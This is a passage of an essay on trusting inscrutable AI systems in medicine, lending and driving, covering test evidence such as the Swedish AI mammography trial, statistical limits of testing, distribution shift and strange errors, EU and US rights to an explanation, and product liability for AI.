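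A system can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. The network achieved this figure almost entirely by matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and the researchers had built in no account of what leads people to crime. Durán concludes that accuracy alone did not justify calling the network reliable.

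### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defends the use of unexplained systems by pointing out that doctors often don't understand the causes involved in their own work. People who want medical AI to explain itself often have in mind something like a structural engineer, who understands the causes involved well enough to say why a bridge will bear its load. Doctors, however, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while the reason it helps remained uncertain.

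Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because lung cancer and death were more common among the treated people. London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

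This argument depends on several premises, which call for different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| People can find out that a method works without knowing how | Outcomes that someone can check, in enough cases |
| The method will keep working | Tests under conditions like those in which people will use it |
| It works better than the alternatives | A comparison with current practice and with simpler models |
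| People can tolerate its mistakes | A description of the mistakes as well as a count |

London accepts that testing has to be demanding, and would limit each system to the exact task on which it has proved accurate. His example is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have kept asthmatic patients out.

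Relying on test results requires outcomes that can be checked, and these are harder for lenders to get than for doctors. Doctors often discover later that screening missed a cancer, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its model could therefore seem excellent while turning away many creditworthy applicants. To measure these errors, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and accept the losses.

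### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for relying on an unexplained system comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. For the half in the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced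 breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the groups should differ only by chance in age, breast density and everything else, including things nobody measured. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 73.8% and 80.5% only about three times in a hundred. Doctors can therefore be fairly confident that the new way of reading caused the improvement, without knowing how the AI system recognises a tumour.

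Cancers found between screenings are an important test because they include those that screening missed, and they are often more aggressive. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers had aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, and had set the limit at 20% more. The trial succeeded because the whole range falls below that limit. ecancer overstates the evidence by presenting the 12% reduction as established. It also reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, so AI support would have been valuable even if the rate of these cancers had been equal.

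The rise to 80.5% may also overstate the benefit to the women. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. Finding either kind raises the percentage, but women benefit only when screening finds dangerous cancers earlier. Results from later screening rounds should clarify how many were dangerous.

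If one of the 82 women whose cancer appeared between screenings asked why nobody saw it, the trial's results would not explain why. They would not even show whether two radiologists would have found it, because the trial compares groups and her mammogram was read in only one way. She would need a radiologist to look at the old image again. ecancer cites estimates that 20 to 30% of such cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram.

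The trial also tested a whole procedure in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that this is the right thing to test. He notes that critics use the term "brute inductivism" for inferring reliability from a model's past performance alone. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist, but scientists can still rely on a procedure that uses what they already know about molecules to filter out or qualify such results. Rathkopf adds that this works only in fields where people know enough to build the checks. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, likewise finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system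 that lacks an explanation. The bank cannot cite the Swedish result to support a model that refuses people before anyone has read their files.

### How much a perfect test proves

Suppose a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for an error rate of 0.1% and smaller for higher rates. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this limit.

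Now suppose that 1% of the people tested, or 30 people, belong to a minority. Since 3 divided by 30 is 10%, the same perfect test result is consistent with an error rate of almost one in ten for this group.

| People tested, with no mistakes | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

To bring the limit for the minority down to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 of its members. A random sample would have to include 300,000 people to contain that many, so it is much cheaper to seek out members of the group. Testers also have to know who belongs to it. The Swedish trial did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so its results cannot be broken down by either.

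Real models make mistakes, which raises the limits. A single mistake in 3,000 cases moves the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. As groups get smaller, the uncertainty soon becomes too large for the test to be of much use. The bank's records might include four bakeries whose street was closed for months, or none. Even if the model has done well overall, its record contains almost no information about businesses in the owner's position.

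### When conditions change

The arithmetic also holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured how well models perform when they don't. They trained models to locate a person in an old silver mine in Germany from a smartphone's magnetic readings, which vary because ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field. They tested 112 model designs in three ways. Precision here means how often a model is right when it names a location, averaged over all 95 possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.01.

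| Data used for the test | Median precision |
|---|---|
| A random part of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| Recordings from a phone not used in training | 0.797 |
| Recordings by a person, and on a phone, not used in training | 0.532 |

Developers commonly use the random test, but here it was misleadingly easy because the researchers had cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of a few seconds. Most of the test stretches were therefore nearly copies of stretches in the training data. The random test was also little help in choosing a model. Once the researchers left out a type of input that never worked, designs that did better on the random test did no better with a new phone or a new person.

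Nearly three years later, Platte and colleagues took a newer phone into the mine and tested the old models again. The best type of model reached a median of 0.42 on the 42 answers that were still possible. Part of the fall was due to the test, because someone had removed the location markers and the researchers could only roughly restore them. When they also accepted the neighbouring section as correct, the figure rose to 0.64.

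Training can also go wrong by chance. Platte and colleagues trained one design 77 times on the same data. It failed completely 34 times, yet its average performance was still far above guessing. Because an organisation uses only one trained model, the researchers would base the decision on how well the weakest 5% of runs perform. Repeating the training only a few times provides little evidence. Even if all nine of nine runs beat guessing, this supports only the claim, at the researchers' chosen confidence level, that at least 55% of all runs would.

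A bank that tests its model on loans held back at random from the same years as the training loans is using the easiest of these tests. It would learn more by training the model on older loans and testing it on recent ones from branches left out of the training data. Even that would not show how the model would perform in a recession unlike any in the bank's records.

Human-written software can fail in the same way. Durán recalls the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity soon exceeded the largest number the software could store. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Investigators traced the failure to one faulty number conversion, which they could hardly have done with an inscrutable model.

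Updates raise a similar problem. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A hospital that installs a later version has to find out how far the trial's results still apply.

### Mistakes no person would make

An error rate doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system that is right in 990. The oncologist says a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the system says she isn't. A reliabilist who considers only these accuracy rates has to side with the system. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the rates are not enough to decide between the two judgments, because the system may make what they call strange errors.

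A strange error results from something in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and it looks wildly wrong to anyone who knows the right answer. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a neural network became 99% sure that it showed a gibbon. Unaltered photographs can also cause such errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who heard him do this would begin to doubt that he knew what a cube was.

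Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 mistakes delays treatment by a week, while nine of the system's ten mistakes do the same and the tenth kills a patient. The system has the lower error rate, but many people would prefer the oncologist. A hospital could in principle account for this by weighting each kind of mistake by the harm it does, but it can't weight a mistake it hasn't thought of, and nobody would think of a strange error. The hospital's safeguards have the same weakness, since doctors who check each other's work look for the mistakes that doctors make.

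Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose answers are never too far from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that testing could not establish this for every possible input, and that the rule might exclude the most accurate models. They still hold developers partly responsible. Nobody can foresee a particular strange error, but people who know that such errors happen have to allow for them and warn patients.

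When a system makes a serious error, Durán defends reliabilism by asking which of the grounds for calling it reliable has failed. In the case of Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her painkillers, he thinks one of these grounds was missing, because nobody had checked whether the program could tell a patient's prescriptions from her pets'. He would excuse a random glitch that doesn't recur when someone runs the system again. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, though it does little for the people already harmed. The excuse would rarely apply to the bank's model, which normally gives the same file the same score.

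Rathkopf and Heinrichs acknowledge that a system that only answers yes or no may be unable to give a wildly wrong answer. Refusing a bakery a loan is never as odd as calling a cube a hippopotamus. In lending, though, this could make matters worse. If a hyphen in the street name had raised the owner's score from 0.12 to 0.31, the refusal would look like any other, and nobody would have reason to investigate.

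### What the bank can answer with its record

If a regulator asks whether the bank was right to use the model, test results can replace an explanation. The bank can show that it tested enough applicants from each group, used recent loans, compared the model with its loan officers and with a simple scorecard, and studied the worst mistakes. Outside auditors can check all this without knowing how the model produces a score. On Simion and Kelp's account, the same evidence would help show that the model is trustworthy at predicting defaults.

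Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it is always enough to justify acting on the output when the action has serious moral consequences. They want people to build a sound process of their own around the model. The difference between believing and acting is easy to miss in screening, because a woman who goes for a mammogram and the hospital both want to find any cancer early, so a good record gives her a reason to accept the system. The bakery owner, however, wants a loan, and the bank's record mostly shows how well the model protects the bank from losses. If it also showed that the model wrongly refused fewer people than the loan officers did, she would have had a reason, before she applied, to prefer the model.

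When a bank refuses a baker a loan, she needs a reason that applies to her bakery, but the AI system's test record covers only other people's loans. Doctors who prescribe lithium face a similar limit, since they know that it helps many patients but not whether it will help a particular one. They can watch how the patient responds and change the treatment. The bank will never see how the baker would have handled the loan, but an employee could look at the bakery's sales since its street reopened in March.

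## Legal rights to an explanation

If the bank doesn't offer to look at those sales, the bakery owner may be able to require it to. Several laws entitle people to know why an automated system rejected their application. With an explanation, she might spot another bakery's debts in her file and have the bank remove them. She might see that the model had no data on the roadworks and ask for a new decision, or find grounds to sue for discrimination. These laws still allow the bank to refuse the loan once it has fully explained why.

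### Whether European law contained such a right

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people rather than companies, so the owner can use it if she trades in her own name. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision or the person has agreed to it, but the organisation must then let the person bring in a human, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. Where a computer decides alone, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

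Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but isn't binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, noting that legislators had dropped the wording from the binding articles. Other scholars thought that information could hardly be "meaningful" if it didn't help a person contest the decision. National courts often took a narrow view. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, not how the factors had affected one person.

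Companies could also avoid giving an explanation because the firm that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, maintained that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. A lender could reply that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The person being scored can then demand the explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score.

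### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU settled most of the remaining dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. It had already told CK her score and that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

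In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined because it thought the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since losing. She sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

- the facts about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
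- the formula
- the value that the agency assigned her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced for other people in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

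The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation has to describe, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision or give their view of it, which they can't properly do until they understand the reasons for it.

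For the same reason, an organisation can't comply by handing over its algorithm or describing every step of the calculation. CK couldn't have used a page of formulas, just as the bakery owner couldn't use a million parameters. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. They also required the agency to explain why the score it had disclosed differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

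A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge can also use this procedure to check an explanation against other people's scores without giving those scores to CK.

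The ruling came more than five years after CK won her first case, and it only set out how the Austrian court should decide the next one. Few people would litigate for that long over ten euros a month.

### Whether a firm with an inscrutable model could comply

CK's case was mainly about secrecy, like that of Eric Loomis. The expert's list of values and ranges suggests that the agency used something like a scorecard, which it could have explained if it had wanted to. The bank can't explain its model so easily. The CJEU held that complexity doesn't release an organisation from its duty, so the bank would have to send the bakery owner something like this:

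> Our model used the 340 entries on the attached list. We fitted it to 300,000 past loans, and it estimated a 31% chance that you would default. We refuse anyone above 20%. If your takings had been 8% higher and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan.

Every sentence in the letter could be true, and the bank could check the last one by running the model again. A court might well accept the letter because it names the data, describes the procedure and shows how a change would have altered the result. But a strict judge could object that it leaves out the "principles actually applied", because it doesn't explain why lower takings led to a score of 0.31 for this bakery. If judges took that view, lenders could not lawfully leave the decision entirely to a model they can't explain.

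The lenient reading is more likely to prevail, because the judges suggested describing how different data would have affected the result. But they left the Austrian court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. The lenient reading also fits the purpose of the right imperfectly because, as Huang and Grote argue, counterfactuals are of little help in challenging a refusal.

Some explanations would probably fail even on the lenient reading. A letter that attributed the refusal mainly to her takings would mislead her about how the model worked if a different comparison group would have made her premises the main factor. If the bank instead used a language model that read her whole file and wrote "refuse", any word in the file might have affected the answer. The bank could list everything the model read, but it couldn't rely on the model's own account of what mattered.

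### Rights when a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right has a large gap because Article 22 covers only decisions made entirely by computer. It doesn't apply if a loan officer considers the computer's score and actually makes the decision. Two newer laws cover some of these cases.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. Its provisions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). A consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, state a point of view and have the lender review the decision. Someone borrowing for a home kitchen could therefore tell the lender that roadworks had cut her income, but the bakery owner can't use these rights because she is borrowing for her business.

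When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets the person affected ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are listed in Annex III of the Act and include software for recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. Article 86 excludes one item on that list, safety components in infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

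This could help the job candidates in Loi and Spielkamp's example, whom a public servant ranked with rating software. The public servant would have to say how much the ranking counted and what else mattered. Most of that answer concerns the public servant's own decision, so it doesn't require knowing how the model works. But if the public servant simply followed the ranking, the ranking is the main element of the decision, and the candidates would still need to know how the model produced it.

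Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it adds nothing for credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers that. This is convincing for consumer loans, but a sole trader whose loan officer relied partly on a score might still need Article 86, since neither the directive nor Article 22 of the GDPR would help her.

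### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the new law doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't address.

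Hardly anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. A rejected candidate might answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Even if that argument succeeded, Article 111 would be a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, which include every high-risk system in use today, the Act binds the organisations that supply and use them only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date.

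Read literally, Article 111 has these effects:

| System | When people can use Article 86 |
|---|---|
| Private employer's system, on the market since 2025 and never significantly changed | Never |
| The same system, significantly redesigned in March 2028 | From the redesign |
| New type of system, first marketed in January 2028 | As soon as an employer uses it |
| System for public authorities, on the market since 2025 and never significantly changed | From 2 August 2030 at the latest |

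A court could read Article 111 more narrowly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that they wanted to give providers time and spare existing products new requirements and certification. A job candidate could argue that this does not justify suspending a person's right to ask an employer about a decision. But Article 111 refers to the whole Act and applies to operators, a term that includes deployers under the Act. The literal reading therefore seems stronger, and it gives companies a reason to bring systems to market before December 2027 and leave their design unchanged afterwards.

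### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A typical reason is that the applicant's credit card balances were too high compared with the limits. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons.

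In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, published guidance saying that a lender couldn't excuse itself by calling its model too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the duty in the statute remains. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't give specific reasons still breaks the rule, though the bureau may be less likely to act.

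American applicants get less information than European law promises, but most people can understand it, and applicants don't first have to prove that a computer decided alone. The rule requires a short list of main reasons, which explanation software has trouble providing. In Hwang and colleagues' case of Alice, the top three reasons changed completely from one run to the next, so a lender could follow the rule and still tell her little. The credit rules also don't entitle applicants to have a person reconsider a refusal.

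Some state and local rules go further. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, under a law that the state re-enacted in May 2026. In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools must have them audited for bias and must notify candidates.

### Dependence on experts

Legal rights like these are meant to give people more power over those who decide about them. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that they can also create new kinds of dependence. One of her examples, all of which concern government, is software that estimates a child's risk of harm at home. Suppose it told parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would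 also let the state direct their private lives through a system they couldn't question.

In Pamuk's view, disclosing more about the model doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary people can't interpret weights or the simplified models that explanation software builds, so they need experts to select and translate the information. Government officials often don't understand their systems either, and the experts they hire may work for the company that built the systems. Those experts can then mislead the officials and the public.

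She proposes that governments justify the system as a whole by explaining why they set it up, what it is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. Her main example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Officials reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. If officials told a student which phrases the tool looks for, the student might avoid them in future, but the government still would not have had to justify the policy.

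This is a good argument for asking more of governments than individual explanations, but a weaker one against giving those explanations. Pamuk accepts that transparency can reveal problems and help people contest decisions. Kathryn would not have learned from a public defence of opioid risk scores that her dogs' prescriptions were in her record. CK's case also shows that the experts people depend on need not be the company's. The Vienna court appointed its own, who asked for far more than the agency wanted to disclose. People rely on doctors and lawyers in much the same way, and it matters a great deal who pays them and who they answer to.

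### Explanations as a regulatory fiction

Górski objects that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the rules while the customer learns nothing useful. He cites studies in which lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar software were unsure how to interpret it. He argues that these methods serve developers who are looking for faults.

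Górski would have lenders justify their decisions instead, as judges do. A judge's ruling sets out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert said so, and a bank shouldn't simply cite a credit agency's score. Górski thinks the existing rights, read broadly, already require this kind of justification.

The CJEU has answered part of the complaint by refusing to accept a bare formula as an explanation. The rest of the complaint is sound, but a justification can also be made up. Górski suggests that a language model constrained by logical rules could write justifications from a customer's file and the output of explanation software. Such a justification could be plausible without reflecting how the system produced the score, and refuting it would not change the bakery owner's score of 0.31.

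The bank can avoid this if the reasons it gives are those of an employee who was free to approve the loan. It must also describe the model's part truthfully, as the words "actually applied" require. It could write that the model flagged the file, and that the employee then considered the roadworks but concluded that the repayments would still take too much of the applicant's profit.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

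Even a clear explanation might disadvantage the person who receives it. In a study reported in UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case in a court that had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Participants rated their trust in the process and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

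| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable, without an explanation | 2.82 |
| The same, with an explanation | 4.22 |
| Intention to appeal, without an explanation | 5.26 |
| Intention to appeal, after learning how the AI worked | 4.46 |
| Intention to appeal, after learning how it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers think explanations build trust by making people feel that the process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. UCD Smurfit School presents the results as encouraging for courts. They are encouraging when a ruling is sound, because a pointless appeal wastes the loser's time and money, but discouraging an appeal would be harmful when the ruling is mistaken. A general description of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation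 did, even though it gives no information about whether the AI was right in that case.

The participants only imagined their cases, and their ratings don't show whether explanations helped anyone tell a good ruling from a bad one. People given an explanation were still slightly more inclined to appeal than not, if 4 is taken as neutral. An explanation that revealed a real mistake might well have made them more inclined to appeal. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of sound and mistaken rulings and seeing whether explanations led them to appeal against the mistaken ones rather than the sound ones.

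Until someone does that, a bank or court shouldn't treat a fall in complaints as proof that its explanations work. It could have staff recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged and count how many were wrong.

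## Legal liability for what a system does

If the bank's recheck finds people it should have approved, a new decision may not make up for their losses. A bakery that has spent a year with failing ovens, for example, has lost customers. Liability law determines whether the bank must pay for such losses. Courts developed most liability rules in cases of physical injury, so an accident is a simpler place to start.

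Suppose a driverless van is delivering parcels for a courier company. Its software speeds up at a gap in the fog, as Carol's did in Kiener's example, and the van hits a cyclist. She breaks a leg and can't work for three months. Her losses come to 60,000 euros. Many countries have special rules for road accidents that would help her, but the general law also offers her several ways to claim.

### One accident and three kinds of claim

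To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and injured her as a result. She might claim that the manufacturer never tested the van in patchy fog. The test logs would show whether it did. If not, engineers could run those tests now to see whether they would have revealed the problem.

The claim is much harder to prove if the developers were careless in training the model. If she says they used too few recordings of fog, she has to show that more would have prevented the crash, and nobody can trace the van's acceleration to particular recordings. An expert could retrain the model with more recordings of fog, but that might cost far more than 60,000 euros. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) attributes this difficulty to unequal access to information. Even if the harm was plainly foreseeable, the victim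 can't get the evidence.

Under strict product liability, the cyclist has to prove that the van was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. People don't expect a van to speed up in fog, so she can point to what it did without explaining why. The manufacturer may still dispute the cause of her injury, for instance by claiming she had no lights.

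If a human had been driving, the courier company would have been liable for the driver's negligence at work, even if it had hired and trained the driver carefully. A court could judge the van's driving as it would a human's, by comparing it with that of a careful person. But software is not an employee and can't be negligent, so the cyclist would have to persuade the court to extend the rule to software or to treat the driving as the company's own act.

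| Claim | What the cyclist must prove | Whether an inscrutable model blocks the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, and that it caused the crash | Often, if the carelessness was in the training; rarely, if someone skipped a test |
| Strict product liability | A defect, her injury and the link between them | Seldom, because the van's behaviour is evidence of the defect |
| Liability for an agent or employee | Careless driving in the course of the company's business | No, but the rule may not cover software |

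### The EU's new rules for defective products

Product liability law will soon be easier to use against software makers in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products from before that date.

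The directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could be such a modification.

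People can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property they use only for work. The cyclist can therefore claim for her injured leg and lost wages, but the bakery owner can't claim for a refused loan. Computer Weekly gives a chatbot's bad career advice as another example of something the rules don't cover.

Manufacturers can't escape liability by arguing that a system learned its behaviour for itself. Courts have to take into account a product's ability to keep learning. In the preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, legislators explain that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. That would largely settle who pays when Matthias's robot dog runs into a child.

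Once the cyclist has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test logs, and to present it in a form she can understand. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

She still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court must presume part of her case in these situations:

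- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. The court presumes a defect.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule that it must keep logs. The court presumes a defect.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. The court presumes a defect.
- The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. The court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
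- Proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court presumes whichever she can't prove.

The last presumption matters most for learned systems. The legislators name machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and they don't expect a claimant to explain how an AI system works or why that makes her case harder to prove. But she must still show that her version of events is likely. A defect would be likely if three other vans of the same model had sped up in fog, but the presumption wouldn't help her if she knew only that a van had hit her at a junction. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

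A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Opacity alone does not establish this defence, because engineers can discover a defect without being able to explain it. Driving the van through patchy fog would have revealed the problem even to engineers who did not understand a single parameter. The defence fits strange errors better, such as a van that speeds up only when one particular shop sign is in view. Even then, the relevant knowledge includes whatever researchers learn while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by issuing software updates. As researchers get better at reading neural networks, fewer defects will count as undiscoverable.

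### How far the new rules have reached

A directive binds governments, so each member state had to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve that had not published a draft. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't invoke the directive against a company and may have to rely on the old rules.

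National laws also differ on some points. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the directive lets it keep that policy. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the last presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording, because it mostly forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

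Germany published its law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German judges will be able to order disclosure from companies and authorities that aren't part of the lawsuit. This could help the cyclist if the crucial test results belong to a supplier. If the supplier refuses, the court can impose penalties but can't presume a defect. An expert can examine secrets such as source code and training data in a procedure open to the other side's lawyers but not to the other side itself.

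At an April hearing summarised in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that German legislators had the power to extend disclosure duties to third parties. The directive's preamble supports the view that they do, because it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the directive does not regulate.

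In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have covered many of the harms that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. People who lose a job or a loan through someone's careless use of AI therefore depend mainly on national law and on rules against discrimination or misuse of data, without the proposed presumption of a link between fault and output.

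### Organisations that point to someone else

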